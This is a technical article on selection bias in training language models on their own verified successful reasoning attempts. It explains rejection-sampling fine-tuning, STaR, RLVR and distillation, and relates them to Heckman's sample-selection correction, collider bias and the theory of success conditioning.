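# Selection bias in models trained on search-filtered successful reasoning

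## How models are trained on their own verified successes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out steps before it gives an answer. Many of these models are trained partly on text that a model produced. Developers have a model attempt many problems, check every attempt automatically, discard the ones that fail, and train on the rest. The method is cheap because nobody has to write solutions by hand.

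Selection bias arises when the cases available for study have been filtered by something related to what is being studied, so that conclusions drawn from them are wrong for the wider population. A training set made only of successes is filtered in this way, and it does not record how many attempts failed, on which problems, or why. Losing that information can be harmless or can change what the model learns, and telling which requires some knowledge of the training procedure.

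### One round of the procedure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over what it writes or does next.

A round starts with problems whose answers a program can check. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much-used source, GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. A problem of this kind might read, "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 20 rolls. How many remain?" The data set has to contain the answer, 16, but doesn't need a worked solution.

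The model then attempts the problem several times. Each complete attempt, called a *trajectory*, consists of the written reasoning, any actions along the way (such as running code) and the final answer. Trajectories for the same problem differ because the program draws tokens at random. Suppose the model produces eight. In one, it multiplies 3 by 12 and subtracts 20 from 36 to get 16. In another, it subtracts 12 from 20 and doubles the 8 to get 16, although nothing in the problem justifies those steps. In the other six, it adds 3 and 12, leaves out the sale or makes a mistake in the subtraction, and gets a number other than 16.

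The simplest search procedure is repeated sampling, which draws complete attempts independently. Tree search divides a trajectory into steps, keeps several unfinished attempts going, scores them and extends the promising ones. The opening "3 × 12 = 36" might get ten continuations and the opening "3 + 12 = 15" none. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two methods by when attempts can affect one another, which in repeated sampling happens only after all of them are complete. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods build candidates by extending the model's own text, so they rarely find a correct solution to which the model gives very low probability.

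A *verifier* then accepts or rejects each trajectory. For the baker's problem, it is a few lines of code that compare the final number with 16. It accepts two of the eight attempts, one with sensible reasoning and one with senseless reasoning, so the acceptance rate is one quarter. The verifier can be a test suite for a computer program, or a proof checker for a formal proof. Where no such check exists, developers may use a second trained model as a judge. Hariri and colleagues class this judge as a proxy whose validity depends on how it was trained.

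A related measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. Cobbe and colleagues reported essentially the same measure as test@N. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/4, as in the baker's problem, pass@8 is about 0.90. For a harder problem with p = 1/100, pass@8 is about 0.08, and even pass@100 is only about 0.63. These rates are made up, but they show why the number of attempts so strongly affects which problems enter the training set at all.

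After dropping the rejects, developers fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The probability of a trajectory y for a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that product. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) write the objective as the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where r is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. The zero removes every rejected attempt from the sum, so six of the eight attempts at the baker's problem have no effect on the model. The two accepted attempts count equally, so training makes the model more likely to multiply and subtract, but also to double the 8.

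The improved model then generates the attempts for the next round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that some developers return to the base model each round and train it on the newest data, while others keep training the latest model. Singh and colleagues returned to the base model. This gave similar results to continuing from the previous round's model on the tasks they trained for, and much better results on related held-out tasks.

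### History

The loop began in board games with *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which introduced *expert iteration* for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A tree search, the "expert", ran 10,000 simulations per move, and a neural network, the "apprentice", learned to predict how the search divided them among the possible moves. The network then guided the next search. With this guidance, the search won 97 percent of its games against the same search without it.

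Expert iteration in this original form had no success filter. The apprentice copied the expert's preferences in every sampled position, whether the game was won or lost, and it improved because the search was stronger than the network being trained. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a game-playing program that likewise combined self-play with search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the conventional engine Stockfish examined 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, because one architecture mastered chess, shogi and Go.

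Theorem proving made success a criterion for selecting training data, because a proof is useful only if a checker accepts it. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) applied expert iteration in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model searched for proofs, trained on the ones it found, and then searched again. With the same amount of computation, this outperformed proof search alone. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) used the same method, gradually adding data each round.

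*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the loop to reasoning in ordinary language. Its method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, started with a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples, and data sets that contained answers but no reasoning. The model wrote one chain of reasoning per problem and was trained on the chains that reached the right answer. When it failed a problem, it tried again with the answer as a hint. After 16 rounds on adding numbers of up to five digits, its accuracy was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained to give the sum without steps.

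Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, replaced the many small rounds with a single large one and called it *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. They drew 100 attempts for each GSM8K training question and dropped those with wrong answers or faulty calculations. From the rest, they kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations and added these to the human-written solutions. The accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent. The 33-billion-parameter version did not improve, scoring 54.6 percent before and 54.5 percent after.

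ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, returned to repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning. On competition mathematics and programming tasks, it beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions, although the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues treat rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one round of ReST-EM, and STaR as a closely related method that makes a single attempt per problem. They say expert iteration differs from ReST-EM by using tree search instead of simple sampling. The methods vary in how they search, how many rounds they run and which model they retrain, but from STaR onward they all train a model to imitate answers that passed a check.

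### The step inside a current pipeline

Developers now seldom use the loop alone. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the technical report on a vision-language model for robots, describes using it between two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and is updated according to the rewards they earn. The developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on data that includes a few tens of thousands of carefully checked reasoning examples, then improve it by reinforcement learning. They next use that model only to generate four attempts at each query, which they filter in three ways. The answer must pass the reward function used in the reinforcement learning, a language model must judge the reasoning coherent and grounded in the image, and the developers favour queries on which the retained attempts agree.

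About a million examples pass the filter. The developers mix them with ordinary question-and-answer data and train a fresh model from the pre-trained checkpoint, instead of further training the model that wrote the examples. The fresh model then enters the second stage of reinforcement learning. The developers say they start again because the generator has a narrow range of behaviour by the end of its own training, which they did not want to pass on directly. The filtered text may still carry over some of that narrowness, since the same generator wrote all of it.

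This arrangement is also used outside robotics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same alternation in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1: a small round of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning on the best outputs of the resulting model, and more reinforcement learning.

### Imitation, reinforcement and distillation

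Evidence about models trained on verified answers comes from three kinds of training, which are easy to confuse partly because one pipeline may include all of them. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a general-purpose model, describes using rejection sampling to build fine-tuning data, then reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints.

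In *success-only imitation*, the loop described above, a model learns to imitate its own accepted attempts, and the rest are discarded. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) is a recent example, with two models that answer questions about weather data by writing code. The 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit on 31.7 percent of its attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0 percent. Each was fine-tuned on a selection of its own successes.

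Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or *RLVR*, uses the same kind of verifier but usually trains on the failures too. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the last stage of the model's training, in which a program can unambiguously check the answer to every prompt. Mellum2 and GLM-5 both build on GRPO, an algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. In the standard version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the baker's problem are accepted, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt has weight +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training then makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Success-only imitation would give them weights of 1 and 0.

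Success-only imitation and RLVR are mathematically close. Zelikman and colleagues show that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard reinforcement learning formula also discards wrong answers, because the zero cancels their contribution. Singh and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps drawing attempts from the latest version of the policy, whereas ReST-EM draws a whole batch from a frozen version. Also, when every attempt in a GRPO group succeeds, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, while success-only imitation trains on every solution. A result about RLVR is therefore suggestive for success-only imitation, but it can't be assumed to hold there.

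In *distillation* the text comes from a different model, the teacher. *Marathoner* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks in three software environments, kept the 40,820 successful trajectories and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them. No environment yielded more than 14,159 successes, so in each one at least 73 percent of the tasks contributed nothing. As in success-only imitation, only successes are kept, but they are the teacher's, so the student may learn to imitate solutions that it would almost never have produced itself. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and training uses the teacher's token probabilities to correct it, without needing to check the answer. GLM-5's training ends with this method, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it to merge separately trained specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields into one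 model.

### Where selection acts

Selection starts with the choice of problems. For mathematics and science, GLM-5's fine-tuning data includes only problems that were challenging for its predecessor. The success filter then removes problems that are too hard for the model generating the solutions. In *SKT* (2026), which distils the use of written skill instructions from teacher models, a task that a teacher never solves within its allotted attempts yields no training example from that teacher. Which problems are removed depends on the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful to a second and too easy for a third.

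Some methods select further among the attempts that pass. SKT keeps the first success. Zephyrus-R1 keeps at most two per question and prefers those with fewer errors in running code, then fewer turns, then shorter text. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53.3 correct attempts per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones remained after repeated calculations were removed. A successful attempt may still contain mistakes that the model later corrected. Zephyrus-R1 accepts such attempts, and GLM-5 leaves the mistakes in the text but does not train the model to reproduce them. Li and colleagues warn that heavier cleaning can erase the failures, retries and recoveries that an agent could learn from. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping more of this material by fine-tuning on whole searches written out as a single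 text.

The *guidance* available to the search also matters. STaR's hints are the clearest example, and the search used by Xu and colleagues scores unfinished attempts against a list of sub-goals. But SKT starts every retry in a fresh session without explaining why the last attempt failed, so its teachers work from the task alone.

Finally, the *verifier* determines what counts as success. Zephyrus-R1 requires both a correct answer and a recorded call to the tool that the question needs, which rules out a lucky guess made without consulting the data. A check that only compares the last number with 16 accepts an answer of 16 to the baker problem whether the model counted the rolls or doubled an irrelevant 8.

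## What econometrics says about learning from a selected sample

Economists studied filtered data long before developers trained language models on the models' own successes. Their standard example is estimating how education affects the wage a woman could earn. Surveys record wages only for women who have jobs, and these women are not a random sample, because a woman is more likely to take a job if the offer is unusually good for her education. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that a regression on such a sample omits a variable, which economists can often estimate and add to the regression. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, describe his method as the most widely used approach to the problem.

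### The missing variable

Heckman's model has two equations. The outcome equation gives the wage:

Y = βx + u

Here x stands for measured characteristics such as education, β for their effects, and u for everything else that affects the wage. The selection equation determines who works:

S = 1 if γz + v > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

The measured characteristics z affect the decision to work, with effects γ, and v covers the unmeasured influences on that decision. The economist sees Y only when S is 1. The model assumes that u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviations σ and 1 respectively, and correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that women whose wages are high for their education are more likely to work than their measured characteristics suggest.

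Across the whole population, u averages zero at every level of education, so ordinary regression recovers β. Among workers, the mean wage is βx plus the average of u for people whose v exceeds −γz. Joint normality makes that average easy to find, because u then equals ρσv plus a remainder that is independent of v. The remainder averages zero however strict the selection is. What is left is ρσ times the average of v above the threshold, and for a standard normal variable that average is φ(γz)/Φ(γz), where φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. So:

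E[Y | x, z, S = 1] = βx + ρσ · λ(γz), where λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

Statisticians call λ the *inverse Mills ratio*. Its denominator is the probability of selection. λ is close to zero when nearly everyone is selected, and it grows as selection becomes stricter.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and selection admits the half of the population with the highest v. The threshold is then 0, φ is 0.399, and λ is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80, so the mean of Y among those admitted is too high by 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.40 standard deviations. If selection admits only the top tenth, λ rises to about 1.75 and the error to 0.88 standard deviations. If ρ is zero, there is no error, however strict the selection.

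If everyone had the same chance of working, the error would be constant and the estimated effect of education would still be correct. Usually the chance varies with x, so the coefficient on x includes part of the change in λ. Variables that have no effect on wages can also appear to have one. In Heckman's example, children affect whether a woman works but not the wage she could earn. Among working women, those with children may still appear to earn less, because the two groups were selected to different degrees.

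### The two-step correction

Heckman's correction estimates λ and adds it to the regression. The first step fits a probit model of the probability of working, Φ(γz), to everyone in the survey, with or without a job. The estimate of γ gives a value of λ for each worker. The second step regresses wages on x and λ, using workers only. The coefficient on x estimates β, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. If the coefficient on λ is close to zero, there is little sign that unmeasured influences on whether someone works also affect wages.

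That can happen even in the standard example, in which Heckman applied the method to a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44. When he allowed for unmeasured influences on past work experience, he found that selection bias mattered for estimates of how much women worked, but found little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wages.

The correction is fragile when x and z contain the same variables. λ is then a function of x, and the regression can separate λ from x only because λ is curved. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) points out that λ is roughly linear over a wide range. At −2, −1 and 0, for example, it is 2.37, 1.53 and 0.80. Over that range, a regression can hardly separate an effect of x from an effect of selection.

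The remedy is a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, which economists call an *instrument* or exclusion restriction. If having children affects whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her, two equally educated women can have different values of λ. We can then find ρσ by comparing the wages of many such pairs. The assumption fails if, say, employers pay mothers less, and we may not be able to detect this from the wage data alone. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which ordinary regression on the biased sample did better than Heckman-type models that lacked a valid instrument.

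### Truncated and censored samples

The first step of the correction needs data on people without jobs. Heckman calls a sample *censored* when the data can be used to estimate the probability that an observation is included, and *truncated* when they can't. A survey of all women with some wages missing is censored, while a company's payroll file is truncated because it lists only employees. An economist who has only the payroll file can't fit the probit model and must get the selection probabilities from another source.

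Winship and Mare illustrate truncation with a sample of families whose incomes fell below 15,000 dollars. Anyone who uses such a sample to study education and income will underestimate the relationship between them. Many highly educated people earn too much to be included, so the highly educated people in the sample mostly have unusually low incomes for their education. Winship and Mare call this *explicit* selection because the outcome, income, alone determines who is in the sample. In *incidental* selection, the outcome only changes the probability of being included.

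### When reweighting is enough

Selection does much less harm when it depends only on things the analyst has measured. If a survey omits many highly educated people regardless of their incomes, the average income at each level of education is still right, but the sample contains the levels in the wrong proportions.

Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, set out the conditions for correcting this bias. Among people with the same measured characteristics x, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and everyone must have some chance of being selected. Under these conditions, which economists call *selection on observables*, an analyst can weight each selected person by 1/P(S = 1 | x), the inverse of the probability that someone with the same characteristics is selected.

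If two equally large groups have mean outcomes of 10 and 20, the population mean is 15. Selection that admits 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second gives a sample mean of 12, and weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.2 bring it back to 15. But selection may also favour people with high outcomes within the second group, which is an example of *selection on unobservables*. If those admitted from that group average 25 instead of 20, the unweighted mean is 13 and the weighted mean is 17.5, so weighting increases the error from 2 to 2.5. Weighting corrects each group's share of the sample but not the selection within groups, and here it gives the most weight to the least typical people.

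Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found this kind of selection in Microsoft's advertising system. A model scores how likely an advertisement is to be relevant to a search, and later filters remove some of the candidates. Across all candidates, the scores differed from the actual frequency of relevance by an average of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the region. Among the candidates that survived filtering, the same model's scores were off by about 8 points. If the filters had used only the score, a score that was accurate for all candidates would have stayed accurate for the survivors. But the filters also used information that the score did not reflect, and nearly all of the added error came from this selection among candidates with similar scores. Somani and colleagues then refitted the scores on the survivors, which cut the error among them by 60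 to 71 percent. This repair made sense because the company needed accurate scores only for the survivors and had relevance labels for them. It would not help an economist estimate what people without jobs could earn, because wages are observed only for people who have jobs.

### Skill and luck among the successful

Selection can also create correlations that do not exist in the population. Suppose that 400 attempts at various problems divide evenly into four groups, according to whether the method was suitable and whether the attempt was lucky. Suitability and luck are then uncorrelated across all attempts. An attempt succeeds if the method was suitable, the attempt was lucky, or both, so 300 succeed. Half of the successes with a suitable method were lucky, while all of the successes without one were. Among the successes, the correlation between suitability and luck is therefore −0.5.

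An effect that two causes share, such as success here, is a *collider*, and looking only at cases where it occurred is *conditioning on a collider*. The best-known medical example is Berkson's bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that two risk factors unrelated in the general population can look negatively related among hospital patients. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn that an unrepresentative sample can distort associations as well as averages, though researchers often expect it to distort only averages.

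Winship and Mare describe an example from college admissions. Studies of students within a college found that scores on the SAT, a US entrance test, were weak predictors of graduation. An analysis that also modelled who applied, got in and attended found that the scores were a strong predictor. One likely reason is that colleges admit applicants with low scores when they have other strengths.

Selecting only successes can make two causes of success negatively related, but this depends on how the causes combine. Suppose 100 attempts have neither a suitable method nor good luck, 100 have only the method, 100 have only the luck, and 100 have both. If the method and the luck each double the chance of success, then 20, 40, 40 and 80 attempts might succeed. Two thirds of the successes were lucky whether or not the method was suitable, so method and luck remain unrelated among the successes. Knowing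 that a data set contains only successes is therefore not enough to predict how two of their properties will be related.

### A test with neural networks

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied the correction to neural networks. In his main simulations, the outcome was a curved function of a single input, plus random noise. The probability that a data point entered the training set fell from about 95 to 5 percent as the input rose. Entry also depended on an unobserved term, whose correlation with the noise Howe varied from 0 to 0.9. In half of the settings, an instrument also affected entry. Each run started with 2,000 points, about half of which entered the training set. Howe ran each setting with eight random seeds.

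He then measured *coverage*, the share of new outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals. The intervals were meant to contain 90 percent. These are the results at a correlation of 0.9, for the region where a point had at most a 30 percent chance of entering the training set:

| Method | Coverage with an instrument | Coverage without one |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected networks | 64.4% | 28.8% |
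| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Both equations fitted jointly | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With an instrument, the two-step correction almost removed the error in the average prediction. Even with the exact selection probabilities from the simulation, reweighting achieved coverage of only 43.1 percent. This was worse than no correction, for the same reason that weighting backfired in the two-group example.

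The joint method's 84.7 percent coverage without an instrument is misleading. Its average predictions were off by 0.58, more than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5, and coverage was high only because the intervals had become very wide. The two-step method's fall from 88.9 to 40.3 percent also overstates the effect of lacking an instrument. In the simulations without one, the unobserved term alone determined which points entered the sample at a given input, so the selection was harsher, and the uncorrected networks did much worse too.

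The simulations favoured the correction because their noise had exactly the joint normal form that Heckman's model assumes. Howe also tested the correction on housing prices and wine ratings, where he imposed the selection himself and included an instrument. The two-step version had the smallest calibration error in the under-sampled regions of any method except a model trained on the complete data. On wine, even the model trained on complete data produced intervals that covered too few outcomes. Howe then used published benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and he had no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a familiar sign that the data cannot identify it.

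### From workers to trajectories

When the model is applied to training on successes, an attempt corresponds to a person, the problem to her education, and acceptance by the verifier to having a job. It's less clear what corresponds to the wage. If it is correctness, the filter selects on the outcome itself. With a perfect verifier, every attempt in the training set is then correct, so a regression has no variation to explain. Bia and colleagues' framework excludes such cases because it requires that the outcome not affect selection.

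Heckman's model fits better when the outcome is a property that the verifier does not check but that tends to accompany success, such as whether the reasoning justifies the answer or how well the method would work on other problems. For such a property, ρ measures how closely the verifier's decision tracks what the developer cares about.

An economist who reports the average wage of working women as the average for all women is wrong by ρσλ. A developer filters attempts so that the accepted ones will be better than average, and therefore counts the same quantity as a gain. The real gain can be smaller than it appears. By the earlier arithmetic, if ρ is 0.5 and the filter keeps the top tenth, the accepted attempts are 1.75 standard deviations above average on whatever determined acceptance, but only 0.88 above average on the quality the developer wanted.

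*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows a flaw in some reinforcement learning methods when rewards depend partly on chance. It does not study language models. The methods learn which actions came before a high total reward, then repeat those actions to get a high reward again. Suppose a bet gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always gives 5. Every record with a reward of 10 contains the bet, so a learner set to aim for 10 will choose it, however much data it has, even though the bet's average reward is only 1.

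The text of an attempt at a mathematics problem determines whether its answer is right, so repeating an accepted attempt word for word succeeds every time. But a method that reached the right answer by luck can fail on the next problem. For example, the model that solved the baker's problem by doubling an irrelevant 8 will get the wrong number when the baker fills 4 trays instead of 3.

The biggest difference from the wage example is that developers can look at the rejected attempts, which exist in full until someone deletes them. No survey contains the wage that a woman without a job would have earned. A developer who can measure a property on every attempt can compare the accepted ones with the whole set, without assuming normal distributions or finding an instrument.

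Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, made this kind of comparison for a method of evaluation. Some researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but run the test only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan show that the resulting error is always

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

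where A is 1 if the model passes the test, C is 1 if its original answer was correct, and Cov is their covariance. Heckman's ρσλ is the form that this expression takes under his normal model, in which the covariance is ρσφ and the probability of selection is Φ.

In Pan and Pan's main experiment, GLM-5.3 attempted 1,000 arithmetic tasks and answered 51.5 percent correctly. Pan and Pan then changed an intermediate value in each task and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. It did so in 50.7 percent of all tasks, but in 58.1 percent of those the model had originally answered correctly. The gap of 7.4 points has a 95 percent interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models that made some errors also had positive gaps, though two of these could be due to chance.

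The gap arose partly because the correctly answered tasks tended to be easier. Weighting by the number of operations in each task removed 23 to 34 percent of the gap, so most of the gap came from something this measure did not capture. Pan and Pan also considered whether some models reach right answers by shortcuts, which would make correctness a collider, but detected none in the main runs.

Rejected attempts can also show how a model fails. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined the wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gave to problems it sometimes solved. On some problems the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding rather than random slips.

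Heckman's original difficulty returns when the failed attempts have been discarded. Someone who downloads a collection of successful solutions, with no record of how many attempts were made on each problem, has a truncated sample. The difficulty also arises for problems that no attempt solved, even if the failures were kept. Correct solutions to those problems are missing, just as wages are missing for women without jobs, and the failed attempts don't contain them.

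Developers could create an instrument by randomly varying the number of attempts at each problem. If each attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5 percent of the time, the same problem has a 19 percent chance of entering the training set after 4 attempts and a 96 percent chance after 64. The instrument is valid only if the number of attempts affects nothing except whether a solution appears. Keeping the shortest of several successes violates this condition, because extra attempts then also change which solution is kept.

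No published work appears to have fitted a Heckman-type selection model to the training of a language model. Pan and Pan come closest, but their experiments concern how researchers evaluate models. They also cite Emily McMilin's earlier work on collider bias in curating training data. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) lists Heckman's model among the classic tools for selected samples, but it too is about evaluation, specifically how to estimate the quality of a model's answers when only some users leave feedback. Its own method is closer to *post-stratification*, which estimates quality separately within groups of similar conversations and then weights the groups by their true shares.

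## What copying successes does when the check is exact

To isolate the filter's effect, suppose that the verifier never makes a mistake, a developer can draw unlimited attempts, and fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of accepted attempts. The filter then does no harm on the training problems, and we can calculate how much it helps.

### The success-conditioned policy

Let p(y | x) again be the probability of trajectory y for problem x, and r(x, y) the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability of y among the accepted attempts:

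p₊(y | x) = p(y | x) · r(x, y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total probability of all accepted trajectories, which is the acceptance rate. A rejected trajectory gets probability zero. The formula divides the probability of every accepted trajectory by Z(x), so a solution that was twice as likely as another accepted solution stays twice as likely.

Suppose on the baker's problem the model multiplies and subtracts with probability 0.15, doubles the irrelevant 8 with probability 0.10, and otherwise gets a wrong number. The acceptance rate is 0.25. Among the accepted solutions, the two methods have probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, the same three-to-two ratio as before.

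Many policies would answer correctly every time, but Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that p₊ is the closest to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old, which is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For p₊, that ratio is 1/Z(x) for every accepted trajectory, so the divergence is log(1/Z(x)), or about 1.4 for the baker's problem and 4.6 for a problem with an acceptance rate of 1 in 100.

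Some versions of RLVR have a related target. They subtract a penalty from the reward, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies the relative weight of correct trajectories by exp(1/β) instead of deleting the wrong ones, and approaches p₊ as β shrinks. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, which would leave wrong answers to the baker's problem with a total probability of about 0.01 percent. Without the penalty, the objective has more than one best policy, and a model that always doubled the 8 would score as well as one that never did.

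A language model learns to predict tokens, not whole trajectories, so the formula also needs a version for single tokens. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives it. Let s be the text so far and a the next token. V(s) is the probability that the original policy π succeeds if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability that it succeeds after adding a. Then:

π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

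In the baker's problem, suppose each calculation is one token, and the model opens with "3 × 12 = 36" 30 percent of the time, "20 − 12 = 8" 20 percent of the time, and "3 + 12 = 15" 50 percent of the time. It reaches 16 half the time after either of the first two openings and never after the third. V is 0.25 at the start, so the new probabilities of the openings are 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The same rule then raises the probability of the right second calculation from one half to 1.

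The token formula and the trajectory formula agree. Adding a token only lengthens the text, so the Q of one token equals the V of the next state. When we multiply the token probabilities along a trajectory, these terms cancel and leave p₊.

### One round on the training problems

A policy that follows p₊ always solves every training problem whose acceptance rate was above zero. A second round on the same problems would change nothing, because the verifier would accept every attempt. If the acceptance rate was zero, the formula divides by zero, and more rounds would not help.

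This depends on the next state in text generation being *deterministic* once the program has drawn a token. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, which training can change.

In actual training, Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues found much smaller gains, though they measured them on test questions that their models had not trained on. They also had a limited number of attempts, and one set of parameters had to fit all the accepted solutions at once. In practice, the gains from an exact filter therefore depend on how well the training generalises, how much the limited sample misses and how closely the model fits the accepted solutions.

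### How much a round can improve a policy

When an action does not fully determine the outcome, one round of copying successes may barely improve the policy. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, where one lever succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505. The original policy pulls each lever half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

Among the successes, 49.5 percent came from the first lever and 50.5 percent from the second, so these shares become the new policy's probabilities. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always pulling the better lever would have gained 0.005, so one round with perfect data closes 1 percent of the gap.

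The successes contain little information about which lever is better, because both levers succeed almost equally often. Russo measures this information with *action-influence*, the average of (A/V)² over the actions that the original policy takes at s. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the amount by which it raises or lowers the chance of success. For the bandit, A is ±0.005 and V is 0.5, so action-influence is 0.01², or 0.0001.

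Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative improvement from choosing the next action by the new policy and all later ones by the old policy
- the distance between the new and old policies at that state, measured by the chi-squared divergence
- the action-influence under the old policy

The chi-squared divergence is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. For the bandit, it is 0.005²/0.5 + 0.005²/0.5, which is again 0.0001. The relative improvement, 0.00005/0.5, is also 0.0001.

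At the first step of the baker's problem, all three quantities equal 1. Two of the openings have a success rate of 0.5, which is twice V, so A/V is +1 for each. The third has a success rate of zero, so its A/V is −1. Changing only the opening therefore doubles the success rate, from 0.25 to 0.5. Changing the second calculation doubles it again, to 1.

If we treat the whole answer as a single action, Q is either 0 or 1, and action-influence is (1 − Z)/Z. For the baker's problem that is 3, which matches the rise from 0.25 to 1, an increase of three times the starting value. The bandit improves much less because its outcome depends almost entirely on luck after the action, while a written answer's outcome is fixed once the text is complete.

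### The trust region

Russo's main theorem shows that success conditioning, which looks like simple imitation, also solves an optimisation problem. Many reinforcement learning methods use advantages measured under the old policy to estimate how much a change in policy would raise the success rate. The estimate becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. *Trust-region* methods therefore look for the largest estimated gain within a certain distance of the old policy, and the developer usually chooses that distance.

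Success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this form. The distance is the chi-squared divergence summed over the states in successful trajectories, and the limit is the action-influence summed over the same states. The original policy and its success rates determine this limit, so nobody chooses it.

The proof uses the relative change in each action's probability, π′(a | s)/π(a | s) − 1, under any candidate policy π′. The estimated gain is proportional to the average product of this change and A/V, and the distance is the average squared change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain for a fixed distance is greatest when the relative changes are proportional to A/V. Success conditioning multiplies each action's probability by Q/V = 1 + A/V, so the relative changes equal A/V, and the distance is exactly the maximum allowed.

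Russo describes the method as conservative, partly because the chi-squared divergence penalizes giving much probability to actions that were rare. With a fixed limit on this divergence, an action's probability can rise from δ to only about √δ. The same limit on the KL divergence of the new policy from the old would allow about 1/log(1/δ). For an action that the old policy took once in a million, these values are roughly 0.001 and 0.07, ignoring constants.

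The word "conservative" can mislead, though, because the limit on how far the policy moves depends on how much success rates differ between actions. If an action with probability 0.01 always succeeds and every other action always fails, action-influence is 99 and the new policy takes the rare action every time.

### The guarantee and a way to check it

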